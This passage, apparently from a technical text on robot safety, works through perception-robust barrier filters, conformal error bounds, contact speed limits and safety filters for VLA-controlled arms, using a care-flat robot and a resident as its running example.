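The repair is to choose a command that is safe for every true state the estimate could stand for. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimate $\hat{x}$ is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ and tighten the barrier condition to

$$\frac{dh}{dt}(\hat{x}, u) - \epsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2\,\|u\|\big) \geq -a\,h(\hat{x}).$$

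The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how much the terms of the condition can change when the state changes slightly. For the base rolling straight towards the resident, $L_1 = a$ and $L_2 = 0$, so the cap on its speed becomes

$$v \leq a\,(\hat{d} - 0.5 - \epsilon).$$

With $a = 2$, an estimated distance of 0.8 metres and an error of up to 0.15 metres, the cap falls from 0.6 to 0.3 metres per second. The proof is that the true distance $d$ is at least $\hat{d} - \epsilon$, so any speed that satisfies this condition also satisfies the original one, $v \leq a\,(d - 0.5)$.

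In this simple case, the designers could have got the same result by moving the limit from 0.5 to 0.65 metres. The term with $L_2$ matters once the base can turn. If the robot's heading estimate is wrong, a forward command sends it off course, and the error grows with speed, so the filter requires a larger margin for larger commands.

Cosner and colleagues repeated the Segway run with a filter of this kind and an error bound of 0.4 metres, and both the vehicle's estimated position and its true position stayed behind the line. The filter protects against error by making the robot stop farther away. The care-flat robot would stop at an estimated 0.65 metres, when the resident might really be 0.8 metres away and unable to reach her cup. If the error bound is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers often deal with this by letting the filter break the condition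 at a high penalty, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not necessarily keep the robot safe.

### Where an error bound comes from

Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's estimates with those of a motion-capture system and chose 0.4 metres as an upper bound on the error. The designers of the care-flat robot could do something similar by putting markers in a test flat. But the robot may later make a larger error than any measured in the trials, for example when low evening sun hits the lens.

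Dean and colleagues instead derive a bound from the training data. They assume that at any state the error is at most

$$k\,r + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples within a distance $r$ of that state, $k$ limits how fast the error can grow between examples, and $\sigma$ reflects the noise in their labels. Suppose $r = 0.1$ metres, $k = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.3$ metres. A place with nine nearby examples has a bound of $0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15$ metres, and a place with only one has a bound of 0.35. The designers therefore know where to collect more images. What they seldom know is $k$, at least for a neural network. Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning research usually analyses the average error, whereas a barrier proof needs a limit on every error.

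Their simulation shows how easily errors can exceed such a limit. The robust filter assumed errors of at most 0.2, and the largest error in its run was 0.201. The simulated Segway stayed safe, but the theorem did not guarantee it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound without any assumption about how the network works. In exchange, the bound holds only with a chosen probability. For the distance to the resident, the procedure is:

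1. Collect 199 images that the network did not see in training, and measure the true distance in each.
2. Calculate the network's error on each image.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a miss rate of 5 per cent, take the error at position $\lceil (199 + 1) \times 0.95 \rceil = 190$.

The bound is the 190th smallest of the 199 calibration errors. Adding the error on one new image makes 200. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, the chance that it is no larger than the 190th calibration error is at least 190 in 200, or 95 per cent. A stricter miss rate needs more data. A miss rate of 5 per cent takes at least 19 calibration errors, because with 18 the formula gives the 19th smallest, which does not exist, and a miss rate of 0.01 per cent takes at least 9,999.

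The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which supplies a safety controller with calibrated obstacle regions, warns that coverage from a limited set can differ from the nominal level. With 199 errors, the actual coverage will usually lie between about 92 and 98 per cent. Designers can compensate by choosing a slightly higher position in the list.

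The argument also depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 200 errors is equally likely. If the designers calibrate by day and the robot works in the evening, the new errors will tend to be larger and the argument fails. Adding the calculated margin can also break exchangeability. Designers record the calibration images while the robot drives with its old settings. The margin then changes the robot's route, so its camera sees the furniture from angles that were rare in those images. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*.

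A single error bound can also fail often in some situations while meeting its overall target. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that perception errors often vary in size with the system's state. Suppose a tenth of the images show the resident in front of a bright window. A bound that covers only half of those images but all the rest still reaches 95 per cent coverage overall. Separate bounds for the window and the rest of the flat would protect her better at the window and let the robot move more freely elsewhere.

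### From single images to whole runs

At ten images a second, a robot processes 36,000 images an hour, so a miss rate of 5 per cent means about 1,800 misses an hour. These will come in clusters, because images taken a tenth of a second apart look much the same. All 1,800 could come from misjudging the same chair for three minutes.

Tightening the miss rate for each image takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent sure of no miss in an hour, the designers could allow one miss in 720,000 images, but they would need about that many calibration images. Dixit and colleagues instead treat a whole room as one calibration case. An off-the-shelf network draws boxes around the chairs in a room, and the researchers calculate how much the boxes must grow to cover every chair from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. That amount is the room's error, and they sort the errors of many rooms to get the bound. The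 bound holds from all those viewpoints at once, so it doesn't depend on which route the robot chooses.

This also makes large boxes less of a problem. If every enlarged box covers the chair, so does the region where boxes from different viewpoints overlap. The robot keeps only the overlap, so the blocked area on its map shrinks as it drives.

The researchers calibrated the system in simulation for a safety rate of 85 per cent, which meant extending each box by 0.73 metres on every side. They then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts, each 8 metres square with four to eight chairs. It avoided collisions in 90 per cent of the trials. For comparison, they calibrated the same network on errors averaged over viewpoints, which gave a margin of only 0.02 metres. With that margin the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

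This is good evidence that the unit of calibration matters. It is weaker evidence for the 85 per cent figure, because 27 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent, and real rooms are not strictly exchangeable with simulated ones. The guarantee is an average over rooms, so if the resident's flat is among the 15 per cent where it fails, the robot may misjudge the same armchair every day. The method also assumes that the obstacles do not move.

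### People who move

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to the movements of a person working beside a robot arm. Their network predicts where 13 of the person's joints will be in each of the next ten camera frames (0.4 seconds). They put a sphere around each predicted position and calibrate its radius for a miss rate of 0.01 per cent. Before each movement, a safety program checks that the arm could make it and then stop without touching the person, wherever the joints are within their spheres.

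Each prediction covers 13 joints over ten frames, or 130 positions. Even if each position has only a 0.01 per cent chance of falling outside its sphere, up to 1.3 per cent of predictions could have a joint outside. The researchers therefore also tried a single threshold, calibrated on the worst joint in each prediction. The table compares both methods with the standard assumption that any part of the body can move at 2 metres per second in any direction.

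| How the spheres are sized | Median volume (m³) | Predictions with a joint outside | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres per second in any direction | 0.686 | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for each joint and frame | 0.090 | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for the whole prediction | 0.413 | 0.046% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The paper emphasises the second row, where the typical volume is 7.6 times smaller than under the standard assumption. The third row looks better for a care flat, because its typical volume is still smaller than the standard one and its failure rate is the lowest of the three. But its largest spheres are bigger than the standard ones, so the robot would sometimes have to stop for no visible reason.

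Neither calibration quite reached its target on the test data. Individual joints fell outside their spheres 0.016 per cent of the time instead of 0.01 per cent. The likely reason is that the calibration and test recordings were not exchangeable, since each set showed a different person. The resident's walking frame and shaking hands would be an even bigger change from the calibration recordings.

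Thumm and colleagues estimated the rate of dangerous failures by replaying the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. With joint-by-joint calibration, the person touched the arm in four of these replays. This puts the rate below one failure in about 120 years of operation, at 99.999 per cent confidence, which is within the range that ISO 13849-1, a machine safety standard, sets for the level collaborative robots commonly target. They stress that this is not enough for certification, because the standard also requires suitable hardware architecture and protection against software faults, and their system has no backup if its one channel fails. The calculation also assumes that the person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, and someone being handed tea by a robot would be there for far longer.

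### Objects the robot misses or mislabels

A margin on position enlarges the region around a detected object, so it offers no protection if the detector misses the child. Dixit and colleagues' method can cover some missed objects, because the boxes around other chairs grow until they cover the missing one, but it cannot help in a room where the network draws no boxes. Treating space as blocked until a sensor has shown it to be free gives better protection. The care-flat robot's laser scanner can do this at floor level without recognising objects, but its beam passes below a child's hand reaching over the table.

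The robot can also locate the child to the nearest centimetre but mislabel her as a small adult, and a filter that uses only distances will then apply the wrong speed limit. Conformal prediction can help with this too, by returning a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set is "adult or child", the robot follows the rules for a child. This works only for labels on the designers' list, so a hot-water bottle that isn't on the list may still be labelled "cushion or bag".

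Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describe a filter that depends on labels from the start. A vision-language model names the hazard, a detector locates it, and a barrier filter keeps a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. If the model names the wrong object, the filter keeps the arm away from that object instead of the hazard. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. On a real arm, it reduced the number of episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. Agarwal and Raghunathan list the assumptions that the real system breaks, including exact geometry and a stationary hazard, and so treat the reduction as an empirical result. The filter also has a serious gap, because it carries out the original command unfiltered when no command satisfies its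 constraints.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

The alternative is to detect that an assumption may have failed and switch to a fallback. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that stating assumptions explicitly helps engineers design systems that degrade gracefully when one is violated. For perception, an out-of-distribution monitor detects possible failures by scoring how much each input differs from the training data and raising an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

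Thumm and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of ordinary images trigger the alarm, and stopping the arm each time would make it useless. Their predictor needs 50 past poses, so even if only 5 per cent of images failed at random, 92.3 per cent of predictions would use at least one bad pose. When the monitor rejects an image, the system therefore fills the gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts new predictions again after three good images in a row. Old predictions cover only 0.4 seconds, so the robot has none left to use if a disturbance lasts longer. This scheme cut the share of unusable inputs by 24 per cent and increased the average position error by 1.9 per cent. But Thumm and colleagues concede that their calibration does not cover reused predictions.

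The monitor separated pictures of people from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but that is an easy test. In the main experiment, it removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, because most failures came from inputs that looked ordinary. Such a monitor can detect a fogged lens, but it can't replace calibrating the errors on clear images.

The system also assumes that exactly one person is present and treats an empty picture as unfamiliar. In a flat, empty rooms and visits from the daughter and her child are normal. The designers would need a monitor that distinguishes an empty room from a failure to detect someone who is there, and a fallback that doesn't use the suspect sensor. The base can brake using only its wheel encoders, but if the camera fails while the arm is holding a cup, the robot cannot safely look for a table to put it on.

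### Learning the safe set from images

So far the designers could write the safe set as a formula. For spilling, they usually can't, because nobody has a convenient equation for how tea moves in a tilted cup. Latent safety filters learn the set from images instead. One network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state $z$, and another predicts how an action will change it. People label recorded images as failures or not, and from these labels a third network learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative when something has gone wrong. The filter then needs a value that looks ahead:

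$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z_a')\Big\},$$

where $z_a'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The value of a state is its present margin or the best value the robot can reach next, whichever is lower. This is the calculation from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, approximates the answer inside the learned model.

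Earlier latent filters left the main controller alone until the value fell too low, then switched to a cautious learned policy. This prevented failures but often stopped the robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) sought the gentler behaviour of a barrier filter, which picks the acceptable action nearest to the one the controller proposed. They found two obstacles. A margin trained on yes-or-no labels jumps at the edge of failure, so the value shows no sign of danger until the last moment. A value trained only on cautious actions is also unreliable for the actions a robot proposes while doing its task. Their system, LatentCBF, penalises steep changes in the margin and trains the value on a mixture of cautious and task-directed actions.

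They tested it on a real arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They had deliberately trained its controller on bad grasps as well as good ones. Each row below covers 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the cautious policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoother margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
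| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the rise in success from 38 to 80 per cent came from letting the robot complete more lifts. From one starting position, LatentCBF turned 20 spills into 20 safe lifts. From another, where the controller's choice of grasp was sometimes good and sometimes bad, the robot succeeded in only 40 per cent of trials and stalled in the rest. Zero spills in 60 trials are compatible with a spill rate of up to about one in 20, which would be too high for serving hot tea.

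Nakamura and colleagues prove a theorem about smoothness, not safety. If $L_V$, $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ measure how sharply the value, the margin and the robot's next state can change with its current state, then

$$L_V \leq L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1, \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on the future and $\gamma L_f$ must be less than 1. A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth value. With the $\gamma$ of 0.995 that they used in training, the theorem applies only if two similar states never move apart by more than about half a per cent in one step. A cup that is about to tip breaks this condition, and the researchers themselves say that nothing guarantees it in a learned model.

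Everything else is learned, including the latent state, the predictions, the margin, the value and the cautious policy that takes over when the filter finds no acceptable action. Nakamura and colleagues say that this rules out formal guarantees. The care-flat robot could still use such a filter against spills, as long as the proved speed filter is applied last to every command. If the order were reversed, the learned filter could turn a safe speed into an unsafe one to keep the tea level.

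## Limiting harm from contact, grasping and learned control

The speed filter keeps the base half a metre from the resident, but the robot can't hand her a cup without reaching into that half metre. Its gripper has to hold the cup while her fingers close around it, and her shaking hand may knock against the metal. Safety for the arm therefore can't mean avoiding all contact. The designers have to limit how hard the arm can hit her and consider what it is holding at the time.

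### How fast the arm may touch a hand

ISO/TS 15066 calls this approach power and force limiting, and sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits largely to a University of Mainz study, which measured the pressure at which pain began at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives force limits of 280 newtons in the first half second of contact and 140 newtons after that.

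A robot can control its speed before a collision more easily than the force during one, so the standard converts force into speed. It models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass $m_R$, the hand has effective mass $m_H$, and the spring, of stiffness $k$, stands for the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum then gives the energy stored in the spring as

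$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu\,v^2, \quad \text{where} \quad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

and $v$ is the speed at which the two approach each other. A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the speed limit:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu\,k}}.$$

The standard gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. It takes the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. Suppose the moving parts of the care-flat robot's arm weigh 12 kilograms and the gripper is empty. Then $m_R = 6$, $\mu = 0.545$, and

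$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.545 \times 75{,}000}} = 1.38 \text{ metres per second.}$$

This limit applies to relative speed, so if the resident reaches towards the gripper at 0.5 metres per second, the arm may move at no more than 0.88. If she reached at the 2.0 metres per second that ISO 13855 assumes for a hand, she would exceed the limit on contact even if the arm were stationary.

The table shows how the limit changes with the load and the kind of contact.

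| Contact | Effective mass of robot | Force limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, empty gripper | 6 kg | 280 N | 1.38 m/s |
| Free hand, 2 kg jug | 8 kg | 280 N | 1.37 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table, empty gripper | 6 kg | 140 N | 0.21 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table, 2 kg jug | 8 kg | 140 N | 0.18 m/s |
| Free hand, narrow edge (0.1 cm²) | 6 kg | 28 N | 0.14 m/s |
| Free hand, knife tip (0.01 cm²) | 6 kg | 2.8 N | 0.014 m/s |

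A heavy jug hardly matters if the person's hand is free, because the hand is so light that the robot arm pushes it aside, but it matters more if the hand is trapped. The standard lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but keeps the same two-mass model. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped hand as infinitely heavy, since it cannot recoil, which makes $\mu$ equal to the robot's whole effective mass. Keeping the base still during a handover also helps, because a rolling base would add its own mass.

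The last two rows follow from the pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues explain that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and that the permitted force shrinks in proportion to the area. At 1.4 centimetres per second, a robot would take over half a minute to move a knife half a metre. Even that limit may be too high, because the model only covers a point pressing into skin, and a blade can also slice. The care-flat robot should carry knives only in a sheath.

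These limits have two weaknesses in a care flat. The resident's skin may be thin and her bones brittle, and her grandchild's hand is smaller than any in the Mainz study, so the designers would need lower limits, which the standard does not supply. The half-mass rule is also crude, because an arm's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious but could miss a hazard in some poses. A more exact formula requires an accurate model of the arm and its load.

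*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most power and force limiting methods assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when the person is across the room. Some researchers switch methods according to distance. The care-flat robot could do the same, moving its arm freely while everyone is beyond the separation distance and obeying the contact limit when someone is closer. Near a table or an armrest, where a hand could get trapped, the limit would be 0.21 metres per second.

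### Hazards from what the robot is holding

The contact formula treats a cup of tea as about 0.4 kilograms of payload. It doesn't account for the tea being hot or the cup passing over a laptop. These are semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and who is present. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns such hazards into constraints that a safety filter can enforce. A language model identifies which combinations of held object and surroundings are unsafe, and control barrier functions keep the robot away from them.

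The care-flat robot shows how a rule becomes geometry. Suppose a laptop measuring 34 by 24 centimetres lies on the table. An ordinary collision constraint would let the robot carry a full cup ten centimetres above it. The rule "never hold a full cup over a laptop" forbids the whole column of air above the laptop. If $x$ and $y$ are the cup's horizontal distances in metres from the laptop's centre, measured along its long and short sides, a suitable function is

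$$h = \left(\frac{x}{0.32}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{0.25}\right)^2 - 1.$$

This formula is negative inside an ellipse that covers the laptop and a five-centimetre margin for splashes. It does not include height, so the rule applies however high the robot lifts the cup. The filter slows a cup approaching the ellipse, just as it slows the base near the resident.

A rule about a knife constrains a direction instead of a position. Let $d$ be an arrow of length one along the blade and $r$ an arrow of length one from the knife towards the nearest person. To keep the blade at least 60 degrees away from her, the designers can use

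$$h = \cos 60^\circ - d \cdot r.$$

If the blade points 40 degrees away from the resident, $h = 0.5 - 0.77 = -0.27$, which breaks the rule. As she walks round the robot, the wrist has to keep turning the blade away from her and will eventually reach the end of its travel. Pointing the blade at the floor avoids this problem for anyone whose body is roughly level with the gripper.

The mathematics guarantees that the cup stays out of the column if the robot has located the cup and the laptop correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the language model listed the laptop as a hazard, or that the robot recognised the cup as full. The danger often comes from a combination, as with bleach in a drinking glass. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tests robots on such cases, for example by telling them to put a container of something flammable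 on a stove.

### Why a VLA model cannot yet be proved safe

The filters described so far correct a main controller regardless of how it works. In many newer robots, that controller is a VLA model. One example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, the main test model for all four filters described below. It takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and returns a "chunk" of several actions, which the robot carries out before it uses the next chunk.

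To prove such a model safe as a whole, engineers would need to describe every image the cameras might produce in the flat and state the safety property in terms of those images. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly the images in which a child's hand is near the cup. Even with such a formula, the proof would have to cover a network with billions of parameters. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, add that a VLA model learns from demonstrations and has no explicit representation of free space. Nothing in it enforces a safety constraint in situations unlike its training data.

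Developers can still train the model on safe behaviour. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, using a simulated benchmark of 75 tasks in five groups. Four groups test physical safety: gripping objects by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a human hand that is holding something. The fifth tests whether a model recognises hazardous instructions, and the better of two models refused only 36 per cent of the subtlest ones. Each group has three levels of difficulty, and the hardest includes conditions absent from training.

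The researchers trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. To make the demonstrations, people marked a few key positions for the gripper and a motion planner filled in the path between them. People then screened the results. In tests, breaking any safety constraint ended the attempt and counted as a failure.

π0.5 did best overall. It completed 83 per cent of the hardest tasks with a person, but only 51 per cent of the hardest tasks near a hand and 35 per cent of the hardest gripping tasks. OpenVLA, an older model, completed almost none of the hardest tasks in three of the four groups. Most failures near obstacles were not collisions. The arm hesitated, moved back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward pose, or carefully picked up the wrong object.

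More training data helped only slightly. π0.5 collided in 12.7 per cent of the hardest attempts near a hand when trained on 50 demonstrations per task, and in 10.0 per cent when trained on 500. If these figures come from the same number of trials as the main results, the difference is about four collisions in 150 attempts, which could be chance. The motion planner, which had exact knowledge of the scene, never collided and completed 87 per cent. Cui and colleagues found better evidence of learning when they removed the obstacles from a scene and the model moved straight to its target instead of copying the detours in its training data. But one collision in every ten attempts is far too many near a hand, and the benchmark does not cover real contact forces or unpredictable people.

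### A filter around one named obstacle

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and filter its commands. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) describes one of the first such filters. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface. The program then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points and puts another around the gripper. The barrier function measures whether a plane can separate the two ellipsoids, and the safety filter keeps them apart. This last step takes about a third of a millisecond.

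Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle, assuming that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Their program can break the second assumption because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud. On a mug, those points could include the handle.

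To test the filter, they built SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because knocking things over often spoils the task. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified or badly measured obstacles, and to parts of the arm behind the gripper, which the filter does not protect, so these collisions do not contradict the theorem. They also tried the filter on a real arm in two tasks, but did not report success or collision rates for it.

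### Using the model's own attention

A vision-language model is too slow to name obstacles at every step, and a filter that uses one only at the start loses track of an obstacle that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes reading the target from the VLA model itself. Such a model has components called attention heads, which determine how much each patch of the image influences the next action. Park and colleagues found one head in π0.5 that puts most of its weight on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter takes that object as the target and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most weight, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

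A separate network tracks the objects 20 times a second. The additional work takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. The barrier again protects only an ellipsoid around the gripper, and the robot stops if no command satisfies the constraints. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

They extended SafeLIBERO with obstacles that move for a second and a half during the episode. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the model collided in 76 per cent of these episodes without a filter, 71 per cent with a filter that used a fixed obstacle position, and 27 per cent with the attention-guided filter. With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the fixed one, with collisions in 27 per cent of episodes against 21. However, the fixed filter had exact information about the obstacle from the simulator,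 which a real robot would not have.

The filter uses the model it is supposed to correct to identify which object to leave unprotected, a weakness that matters for a care robot. If the model mistook the resident's hand for the cup, its attention would be on her hand, and the filter would exempt the hand from protection. Cui and colleagues found that VLA models sometimes reach confidently for the wrong object, so such a mistake is plausible.

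### Protecting the whole arm and the held object

Wilkinson and colleagues published a filter in September 2026 that protects the entire arm and doesn't need to name any obstacles. Depth cameras and laser scanners divide the workspace into small cells and mark each as occupied or free. A program then computes a safety function $h$ by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \quad f < 0 \text{ in free space}, \quad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}.$$

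In one dimension this is easy to picture. Between two walls a distance $L$ apart, with $f = -c$ for a positive constant $c$, the solution is

$$h = \frac{c}{2}\,x\,(L - x),$$

which is zero at both walls and highest halfway between them. In three dimensions, the equation likewise gives a smooth function that is positive throughout free space, whatever the shape of the clutter.

The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between points. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points around it. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the held object will then stay clear of obstacles if it fits inside the volume the filter assigns to it, doesn't move within the gripper and starts out clear of everything else. An object resting on a table breaks the last condition when the gripper picks it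 up, and the filter can then only steer it towards the safe set. Tea in a held cup breaks the condition of not moving, since it can spill even when the cup stays in the correct position.

Computation time is the main obstacle to using this method on a robot. Computing $h$ on a single grid with one-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds. Using large cells for the whole workspace and small ones only around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

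On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. The researchers also reran Hu and colleagues' filter with the correct obstacle names supplied, and it reached 73.0 per cent. Much of the difference came from the points around the held object, without which the new filter reached only 76.7 per cent. On a real arm, the filter let a VLA model put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, but the paper gives no failure rate for this demonstration.

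The guarantee still depends on perception, partly because the robot has to identify the objects it is allowed to touch. On the real arm, a detector draws boxes around the target and its destination, and the program clears these boxes from the map. If the resident's fingers are inside the box around the cup, the program may clear them too.

### Following a moving hazard

The filter that Agarwal and Raghunathan published the same month protects less of the arm but needs less computing power. It uses five ellipsoids, three of them along the forearm, and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. After the system names and locates the hazard, it tracks its movement from changes in the camera image and updates the position every five steps, or about four times a second. It assumes the hazard does not turn much and stays at the same height.

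The simulated collision rates given earlier for this filter are averages over six conditions. The hazard stood still in one condition and moved at 5 centimetres per second in the others. At that speed, it travels just over a centimetre between updates. A hand reaching at 2 metres per second would travel half a metre in the same time. The results therefore apply to slow hazards, such as a sliding bottle, and are little guide to how the filter would handle fast ones, such as a child's grabbing hand.

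Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured the effects of the filter's parts separately. With stationary hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut the collision rate from 31.31 to 25.19 per cent. When the hazard moved farthest, collisions occurred in 30.29 per cent of episodes with a filter that kept using the hazard's starting position, 22.44 per cent with the complete system, and 18.43 per cent with a version that had exact knowledge of the hazard. Even perfect perception would not have made this filter safe, partly because it predicts the forearm's motion only approximately and carries out the original command when it finds no safe one.

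### The cost in completed tasks

The table compares each filtered model with the same model unfiltered. "Safe success" means completing the task without a collision. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the filters.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | Not reported |
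| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Stationary | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |

On average, the filters barely reduced task success, if at all, and safe success rose considerably. However, in the tasks that varied the target object, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced task success from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent, partly because the model kept trying to pick up objects that the filter blocked it from touching. Hu and colleagues describe another cause of lower task success. Their filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as high above the table, and the model then behaves erratically and never returns to its task.

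The robot also gets stuck more often. With stationary hazards, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, without its tracking, raised the share of the model's episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed task from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent. That is a good trade in a simulator, but in the flat one handover in five could end with the robot holding a hot drink and making no progress, so it needs a planned way to put the cup down.

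All four filters are designed to prevent contact, and none limits how hard the arm presses when contact is part of the task. During a handover, the filters have to exempt the cup from protection, and the resident's fingers are around it. The contact speed limit is most useful here. Designers could limit the gripper to 0.21 metres per second, or 0.18 with a heavy jug, throughout every handover, using only the joint encoders and a reasonable estimate of the load. This limit does not depend on recognising anything, so it would still apply if the VLA model had mistaken her hand for the cup.

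## Choosing actions that prevent harm

The contact limits, like the filters, restrict what the robot does to people. They wouldn't help if the resident were walking with her frame towards a wet patch on the kitchen floor. The robot isn't about to hit anyone, so a filter has nothing to correct, and the robot could go on opening the curtains without breaking any limit. To prevent a fall, the ethical layer has to predict it, find an action that could stop it, and put that action ahead of the robot's current task.

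### Why a veto cannot start a rescue

Early ethical layers worked by veto. Bremner and colleagues trace the idea to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose "ethical governor" was a design for military robots. The main controller proposes actions, and the governor tests each one against a set of ethical criteria. If $A$ is the set of proposed actions and $N$ is the set of actions that the norms allow, the robot may choose only from

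$$A \cap N.$$

This works well for norms about what the robot must not do, but it cannot add an action that is missing from $A$. Suppose the controller proposes opening the curtains or waiting at the charger. Neither action injures anyone, so the governor approves both, but neither stops the resident from walking on to the wet floor.

Adding a norm against letting people come to harm doesn't solve the problem, because the governor could then reject both proposals and leave the robot doing nothing, which the new norm also forbids. Bremner and colleagues conclude that an ethical layer must be able to generate actions as well as judge them.

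### The consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a robot that could start a rescue. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes its "consequence engine", which simulates every available action and scores the outcome for each person and for the robot. In the paper's illustration, an actor scores 0 for staying safe, 4 for being in a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses as usual. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person.

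Suppose someone is walking towards a hole. If the robot carries on with its task, the person's danger score is 10 and the robot's is 0. If the robot gets in the way, they collide and both score 4. A robot should normally avoid collisions, but here the engine chooses one because it is less dangerous for the person than falling into the hole.

The engine could find this option only because the controller gave it every possible destination. Bremner and colleagues explain that the 2014 experiment divided a small arena into a grid and treated each square as a choice. They doubt that this would be practical in most settings. A 40-square-metre flat divided into squares ten centimetres wide would have 4,000 of them, and the robot would have to simulate moving to each one before every decision.

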